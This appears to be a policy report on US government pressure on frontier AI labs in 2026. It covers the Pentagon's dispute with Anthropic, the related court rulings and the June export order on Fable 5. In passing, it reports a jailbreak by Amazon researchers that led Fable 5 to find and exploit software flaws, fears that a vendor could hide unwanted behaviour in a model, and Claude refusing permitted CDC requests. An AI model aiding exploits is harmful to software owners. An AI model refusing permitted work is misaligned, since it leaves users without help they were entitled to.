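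Government ownership would help most if the country needed a lab to keep its best model off the market for years. A private company that depends on sales could not afford to do this for long, but Congress could fund a public lab indefinitely. Even then, the government could instead pay a private lab to withhold the model. A takeover would also not bring SL5 security much closer, because the government would inherit the same buildings, staff and chips.

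## What pressure does to researchers, investment and military access

A government that took over a lab would keep the lab's buildings and chips, but the researchers could leave. Even without a takeover, pressure on a lab could reduce the US lead that officials wanted to protect. Researchers might resign or work less willingly, investors might demand better terms for taking on political risk, and security clearances and approvals might lengthen every round of development.

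### How coercion could slow a lab

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, describes this process in detail. The essay, which jhallard calls a thought experiment, starts from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026 and extends it into an invented future. It can therefore explain how a slowdown might happen, but not how large it would be.

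In the story, the Pentagon first forces Anthropic to supply an existing model on the Pentagon's terms. This does the lab little harm, and the model is out of date within months. Officials then ask for the newest model and find that it refuses some military tasks, because training built the refusals into its weights. After a legal fight, the government makes the lab retrain it. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late, write memos to protect themselves and make fewer decisions on their own. Three or four senior researchers resign within about a month, and reorganising their teams slows projects unrelated to the government.

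Investors then pay less for the lab's shares. The lab has promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, assuming it could always raise more money. To prevent a collapse, the government guarantees these commitments and in return demands board seats, reports and more classified work. Clearances divide the staff into those who may discuss a project and those who may not, and by the time the government controls the lab, it has fallen behind the frontier.

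All this depends on a few researchers being very hard to replace. According to jhallard, labs have no reliable method for building a better model, and much of what their best people know is not written down. Many of these people are already rich, so a pay rise will not keep them. The essay's main example is Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up. But by late November 2026 Meta held fourth place on Arena, which suggests that a lab can rebuild a strong team by spending money, though slowly.

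Political risk that deters investors slows research only when it reduces the amount a lab can raise, and that probably requires investors to fear losing most of their money. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so it sold about 7.9% of the company. If political risk had cut the valuation by 20%, it would have had to sell 9.9% to raise the same sum. Existing shareholders would have been worse off, but the lab could have bought just as many chips.

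Small delays matter more than they seem to, because they recur. If a lab needs *c* months to develop each model and approvals add *d* months, its speed falls by

*d* / (*c* + *d*)

If a lab produces a new model every four months, a two-week approval for each model slows the lab by 11%, which shortens the American lead by about 1.3 months each year. A one-month approval slows it by 20%, which shortens the lead by 2.4 months a year. The loss is smaller if researchers can start on the next model while they wait, as they usually can when officials hold up only a release. It is larger if they need permission for each experiment.

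The essay also contains a strong objection to its own argument. As labs automate research, they will depend less on people who can quit. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated work would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, whose executives the government knows how to pressure. If so, coercion would do less damage later than now, and officials who wanted control would have a reason to wait.

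### Foreign-born researchers and clearances

American AI research relies heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include universities as well as companies, and a first degree only roughly indicates where someone was born.

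With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a security clearance. No frontier lab publishes its researchers' citizenship, so the share who could qualify is uncertain. If everyone with an American first degree and half of the others were citizens, about 69% could apply. A fully classified national project would then exclude nearly a third of the country's best researchers because of their citizenship. Some of the rest would fail the background checks or refuse to undergo them.

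Clearances are also slow. Individual top-secret checks often took most of a year in the mid-2020s, and Anthropic's company clearance took 18 months of vetting. A lab whose lead lasts only four to eight months cannot easily keep a key researcher off a project for that long. Requiring clearances only for a small team that adapts finished models for the military therefore does much less harm than requiring them for everyone who builds the models. Anthropic served classified customers with a small cleared team for two years while most of its staff worked normally.

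Researchers on temporary visas are even more exposed. jhallard suggests that officials could reward cooperative labs with quick visa renewals and punish others with slow ones, and thinks that threatening these researchers' right to work might damage the industry more than seizing its machines. The June 2026 export order, which also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, showed how suddenly such a problem can arise.

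The best-measured precedent is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that began in November 2018. Prosecutors charged many academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding rather than for spying, and several cases collapsed before the department ended the campaign in February 2022. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, although 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. A group that had campaigned against the programme organised the survey, so frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer.

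Studies of scientists' behaviour support this. Researchers at Stanford found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75% after the programme began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere. The gap was larger when the study gave more weight to widely cited papers. The pandemic and generous Chinese job offers explain some of the departures.

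This is good evidence that investigating people for their links to China drives some of them there, which weakens American research and strengthens China's. It is weaker evidence of how researchers would react to a dispute over contract terms, in which nobody at the lab risks prison. When Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, about 4,000 signed a letter but only around a dozen resigned.

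### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive hacking, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

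In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal weapons without human control and on some kinds of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

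On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

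Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to switch. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, and a few days later his department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

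The written case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were "very close".

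OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it kept limits similar to Anthropic's, partly through technical safeguards that it would run itself. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to employees. After criticism, including from OpenAI's own staff, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

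### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
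| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that they lacked legal authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company in unrelated business. She pointed to several signs that the security rationale was an excuse. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules gave that task to the department's intelligence chief. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

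The appeals court in Washington gave officials far more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during an armed conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that a model's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation.

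Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for a security risk in both the department's own use of Claude and its contractors' use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

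Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but not from the rest of those contractors' business. That wider ban was the part of Hegseth's order that most threatened Anthropic's income.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected it to take the case because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive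 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force in December 2026.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The government's main argument concerns who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can limit what the armed forces do, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the Pentagon in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its model, because commanders then cannot be sure what the model will do for them.

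Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. A model can also refuse a request on its own. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently because its safeguards were not designed for that agency's work. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could cost lives.

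Anthropic replies that its limits were terms of a contract and gave it no power over operations. According to the California court's order, it was undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or switch off a model the Pentagon had installed. The government later dropped its claim about remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into its next model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, but these tests cannot find every hidden behaviour. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model, so its replacements would carry the same danger.

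Lawfare argued that Claude did raise concerns for the government about the supplier's reliability, but that the designation went beyond what the law allows. It found only one earlier public use of either statute, in September 2025.

The Pentagon has a good case for switching to a supplier that sets fewer conditions, because a military that plans operations around a model needs to know in advance which tasks the model will perform. This does not justify trying to cut the original supplier off from its other customers, which gives the armed forces no additional capability. The dispute over surveillance is harder to settle by changing suppliers, because "lawful" uses include any that the law has not yet addressed. Congress could set limits that bind the government whichever model it buys, and suppliers would then have less reason to set their own.

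### What the dispute cost both sides

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if fully enforced, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship, and investors had raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

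The feared loss was not visible in Anthropic's overall results. Its annualised revenue (recent monthly sales projected over a year) rose from about $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion by early April. Trump's ban and Hegseth's order were in force for four weeks of that period. A loss of $3 billion a year would have been about a fifth of the February figure and a tenth of the April one. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic reportedly sought a valuation of over $2 trillion, more than five times the one investors had accepted in February.

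The government told the court that this growth showed Anthropic had not been harmed. Judge Lin answered that the company's position reflected the court's own order, which had suspended the measures. She was right that the spring results cannot show what full enforcement would have done, but they do show that the president's public attack and about a month of real penalties did not drive away enough customers to stop the company's growth.

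The dispute also did not set off a wave of departures from Anthropic. Hundreds of people at its competitors Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting its limits, and 38 employees of leading AI companies filed a brief in the California case arguing that the punishment would discourage researchers from discussing the dangers of their own technology. A lab can lose staff by accepting the government's terms. The best-known resignation was at OpenAI, whose head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left in March over its agreement with the Pentagon.

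The harm to the military is harder to measure. Contractors reported terminated contracts and disrupted work, and some had to redesign products that included Claude. The 180 days the Pentagon had given itself ran out around 1 September. Ten days later, officials were still preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the change took around seven months, which the staff who made it could have spent on new uses of AI.

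The armed forces got replacements close to what they had lost. In December 2026 OpenAI's best model was only three points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index, although that index does not test military tasks. By September the Pentagon was also deploying versions of frontier models adapted for its own needs. It could exclude one supplier because it had at least three others to choose from, an advantage of competition between labs that a merger would remove.

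The government also never gave up Anthropic's most dangerous model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on the model before letting anyone outside the company use it, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, ten days after the public announcement, Amodei met senior White House staff to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) started using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose head had called Anthropic a threat to national security. If the agency did use Mythos against Chinese networks, as reports cited by The Cairo Review suggest, Anthropic's cooperation let the United States keep the military capability that mattered most in its contest with China.

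### Did Anthropic slow down?

Anthropic's public record shows no slowdown. It announced Mythos less than six weeks after the designation, and had the highest-scoring model in the world in June and again in December. OpenAI gained no obvious advantage in capability from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

This record could easily hide a small slowdown. If the dispute had slowed Anthropic by 10% from March onwards, the company would have lost about four weeks by early December. Labs release models at irregular intervals, so outsiders could not detect a loss of that size.

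Several other causes could also have masked the damage. Anthropic was reportedly already using Mythos internally in February, so the spring's success came from work done before the quarrel. Demand for AI grew so fast that the company could lose government customers and still expand. Its stand attracted public support, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store within days of Trump's ban. Many employees had joined because they cared about AI safety, and they may have worked harder for a company that defended its principles even at the risk of losing customers. If the company had given in, the pressure might have affected them quite differently.

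Other events worked against Anthropic. From April, its security effort diverted engineers from product work, and in June the export order took its best models off the market. If the company had fallen behind in the summer, nobody could have said how much of the delay the Pentagon had caused.

The dispute also never reached the point where jhallard expects serious harm. In the thought experiment, a fight over terms of use leaves the lab "bruised but intact", and the slowdown begins when the government forces researchers to retrain a model against their convictions. In reality, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't, and nobody at Anthropic was forced to build anything. The essay also predicted that a public confrontation with the president, together with prominent resignations, would make investment scarce. This was partly tested when Anthropic had the confrontation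 without the resignations, and its valuation rose.

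## What the June 2026 export order did

The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June took Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the world, off the market for 18 days. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, never stopped the company from selling a model to the public. The order is the clearest test so far of direct government control over a model's release. The test is limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and a strong Chinese competitor appeared at almost the same time.

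### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

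At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer and announced this that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale.

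Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other covers products that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when the department withdrew the order.

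### Why officials acted

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

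Anthropic disagreed. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look minor, but its claims were specific enough for other experts to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

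The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. According to the government, Anthropic dismissed the first warnings and said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials gave no details at first and just asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

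Both accounts come from unnamed people and are partly compatible. A company that received a demand without evidence would naturally have argued, and officials who thought the danger was urgent would have seen this as stalling. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

Officials may have had another reason. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Lutnick's letter named the risk that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia would use the models. But officials who knew of one such group could have asked Anthropic to cut it off without shutting out every foreigner.

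Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review. Skipping that review can make an order faster, but it gives fewer people a chance to catch a mistake.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

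Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company changed and promised. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens conversations with the main model, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The company also made four commitments:

- to give officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
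- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publication
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry

In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "releases" of the two models, but he did not explain what this meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

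### The limit on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, the administration restricted a second lab without issuing an order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, releasing the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

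In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed the government's approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. OpenAI received the government's request while its main competitor's best model was shut down, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. Kessler later made the threat explicit when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June order.

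### Where customers went

One analyst used OpenRouter's traffic data to estimate what customers did. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* gives each company's share of the tokens that users sent to models:

| Share of OpenRouter tokens (%) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
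| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| The five Chinese developers together | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The five Chinese developers together held about 68% in the week of the order and 66% two weeks later. GLM gained 6.7 points while the other four lost 8.5, so GLM probably gained largely at their expense, although the analyst concluded that it had taken most of the share Anthropic lost. Some Anthropic customers may still have switched to GLM, since total shares do not show how individual customers moved.

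About half of Anthropic's 3.1-point fall in share reversed the gain it had made in the week of Fable 5's launch. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week to 32 trillion in the last. Anthropic's traffic therefore rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before it released Fable 5 to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was unavailable.

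The analyst also lists OpenRouter's daily counts, which show that Zhipu's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, between 1% and 2% of the total. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the shutdown, GLM's traffic was only 50 billion tokens. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, when Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 on the service. This timing suggests that the new model's appeal drove GLM's growth more than the loss of Fable 5 did.

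The weekly shares also add up to different totals, almost 100% in the week of the order but only about 95% in the last week. Counting only the eight listed companies each time puts Anthropic's final share at 18.5% and the Chinese developers' at 69%, slightly more than before. The data are therefore too rough to show whether Chinese developers as a group gained or lost a point or two.

Public token counts also leave out what customers paid. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used licensed OpenRouter data on individual users' spending, and four main findings of an earlier study based on public counts changed as a result. The licensed data end in April, before the order.

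### How to isolate the order's effect

GLM-5.2 would have won customers in June even without the export order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Zhipu began rolling it out on 13 June as an open-weight model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses because Fable 5 was so new that few companies had come to depend on it, and its users could fall back on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

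A sound comparison would follow the same customers over time. Researchers would take a group that had used Fable 5 and a similar control group that had used only Opus 4.8, then record how much each group spent with every developer before, during and after the shutdown. The order's effect would be

(change among Fable 5 users) − (change among the control group)

Suppose GLM's share of spending rose by seven percentage points among Fable 5 users and by five among the control group. The order would then explain about two points of the rise, and GLM-5.2's own appeal the other five. Comparing foreign and American customers could also help measure the fear of future orders, because both groups lost the model but officials had aimed the order only at foreigners.

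*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this method to test whether losing Fable 5 made programmers less productive. It followed 297 developers who had used the model in its first three days, with 8,908 Opus 4.8 users as the control group. Anthropic's programming tool can label code changes with the model that helped write them. During the shutdown, the share of the first group's changes labelled Fable 5 fell from 82% to 1%, and about three quarters were labelled Opus 4.8 instead.

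The developers did not slow down. Each submitted an average of 4.8 code changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards, including changes made without Claude. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes that became part of a project within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. This measure could easily miss an improvement, because over 90% of changes were included that quickly anyway and the developers approved nearly all of them themselves.

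Hua's study is less informative about customers who left Anthropic, because its figures for each model's share cover only work done with Claude. After Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 27% of the group's changes. This does not necessarily show a loss of trust, because Hua had chosen people who used the model in its first days, so their early use was bound to be high. Anthropic had also made the returning model less attractive by sending some routine coding requests to Opus 4.8 and at first letting many subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about both measures.

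### Shares, sales and purchasing

Gordon reported that Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong on 15 June. In August, five Democratic senators argued to the administration in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that unpredictable restrictions help China. They wrote that the stock of a Chinese lab on the Entity List, presumably Zhipu, had roughly doubled after the order. But Zhipu had also just released its best model, and its shares had already risen by more than 800% since January, which is equivalent to doubling every seven or eight weeks.

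Later figures do not show that American companies left Anthropic for long. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Its data showed OpenAI regaining ground in August (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). The June shutdown could explain this, but OpenAI had also just released GPT-5.6. By November, Anthropic was rising and OpenAI was falling (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*). Ramp (2026) also named Anthropic the year's fastest-growing software company among its customers. Ramp's figures are weak evidence about foreign buyers, who had the most reason to leave.

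Anthropic's October IPO filing showed rapidly growing sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). The company listed its conflict with the Trump administration as a risk to investors.

The order gave companies a new reason to change how they buy AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that some businesses stopped mid-task when they lost access to the models. They usually had no claim against Anthropic, which was obeying the law, and existing plans for supplier failures did not cover a government order. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who use AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended reviewing export-control risks before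 buying a model.

Many companies can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, and it need not be Chinese. But in late June the administration was restricting the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a backup from another American lab protects a customer much better against technical failures at its main supplier than against government restrictions. The consultant Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would explore non-American models until officials explained their criteria.

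### What the government gained and what the stop cost

The fix for Amazon's method probably added little security. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same help from several weaker models, including a Chinese one that no American order could withdraw. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. The senators described how such caution can backfire. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help. Those refusals may have been unrelated to the June order, but stricter safeguards make such cases more likely.

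Anthropic's testing commitments were more valuable, though many of them extended existing work. The company had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and had let them examine Fable 5 before its release. It now also promised staff, computing power and expanded access to safeguards. Officials might have obtained much of this without a shutdown, since Anthropic already supported a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent and fair. The government's larger gain was leverage over every lab. Two weeks after the order, for example, OpenAI accepted a restriction that no law required.

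The 18-day ban took up a meaningful part of the time a lab has to sell a model before rivals match it: 15% if the American lead is four months, and 7% if it is eight. Investors, however, worried mainly about a longer ban. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, kept its median estimate of Anthropic's value near $1.1 trillion throughout. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and rose to about $720 billion after officials lifted it.

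Officials could have avoided some of this disruption by giving notice. With a private warning and a week to respond, Anthropic might have trained the classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, or at least built a way to keep serving Americans. Waiting would have been riskier if the flaw was as serious as officials believed.

The halt in sales did not stop Anthropic's research. The order restricted who could use two finished models but left the company free to train new ones. Its American employees could legally keep using both models at work. Its foreign employees could use neither for 14 days, until the second letter allowed them to use Mythos 5. If foreign employees did a third of Anthropic's research and had stopped work for those two weeks, the company would have lost less than five days of progress. Those employees still had Opus 4.8, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. Anthropic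 released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, although it must have started developing both before the order.

A longer ban could have damaged research much more than these figures suggest. After several months, Anthropic would have had less revenue to spend on chips, and foreign researchers would have had good reason to move to a lab where they could use the models they built.

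## How allies respond

The June 2026 export order treated foreign nationals from allied and rival countries alike, so a British government tester faced the same restrictions as a Chinese spy. Allied governments could not overrule the order. But they control several things that American AI depends on, and over a few years they can buy models elsewhere or build their own.

### What allies supply

American labs sell to allied companies and governments, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon run data centres across Europe and Japan. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, although that includes countries such as India that are not treaty allies. Belfield writes that Britain and Canada have skilled AI researchers, and that Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity for industry.

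The allies' main leverage is their role in the chip supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory those chips need, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits. American chip controls on China would also be much weaker without the restrictions that the Dutch and Japanese governments have placed on their own exports of chipmaking machines since 2023.

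Belfield points out that allies excluded from an American project could withhold these resources and pool them in a project of their own. Even a failed attempt would slow the American project relative to China's. But he considers this a distant second best for the allies, and doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk losing American protection against China. Washington also has leverage over the suppliers. ASML gets the light sources for its best machines from a factory in San Diego, and North American customers provide about 70% of TSMC's revenue.

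An open embargo on the United States is therefore very unlikely. An ally would lose much less by quietly refusing to cooperate. The next time Washington wanted tighter limits on sales to China, for example, the Dutch government could take a year to decide.

### Britain's bomb, France's computers and Europe's satellites

Allies have responded to American control of an important technology before. Three cases show how long a substitute can take and when it succeeds.

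| American control | Allied response | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 ban on sharing nuclear information | British atomic bomb, begun January 1947 | 5 years 9 months to the first test | Worked, and sharing resumed in 1958 |
| Refusal of large computers for French nuclear weapons work, 1960s | Plan Calcul, begun 1966 | 9 years until France gave up | No competitive French computer maker |
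| Military ownership of GPS | Galileo satellites, approved March 2002 | 14 years 9 months to the first services | Works, alongside GPS |

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain expected the partnership to continue after the war. But in August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the US government from sharing nuclear information even with close allies. Five months later a small group of British ministers decided to build a British bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), from the British government's history blog, notes that the group knew the country could not afford it, and that the ministers in charge of spending were not at the meeting. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and his colleagues wanted a deterrent that did not depend on Washington, and NATO did not yet exist.

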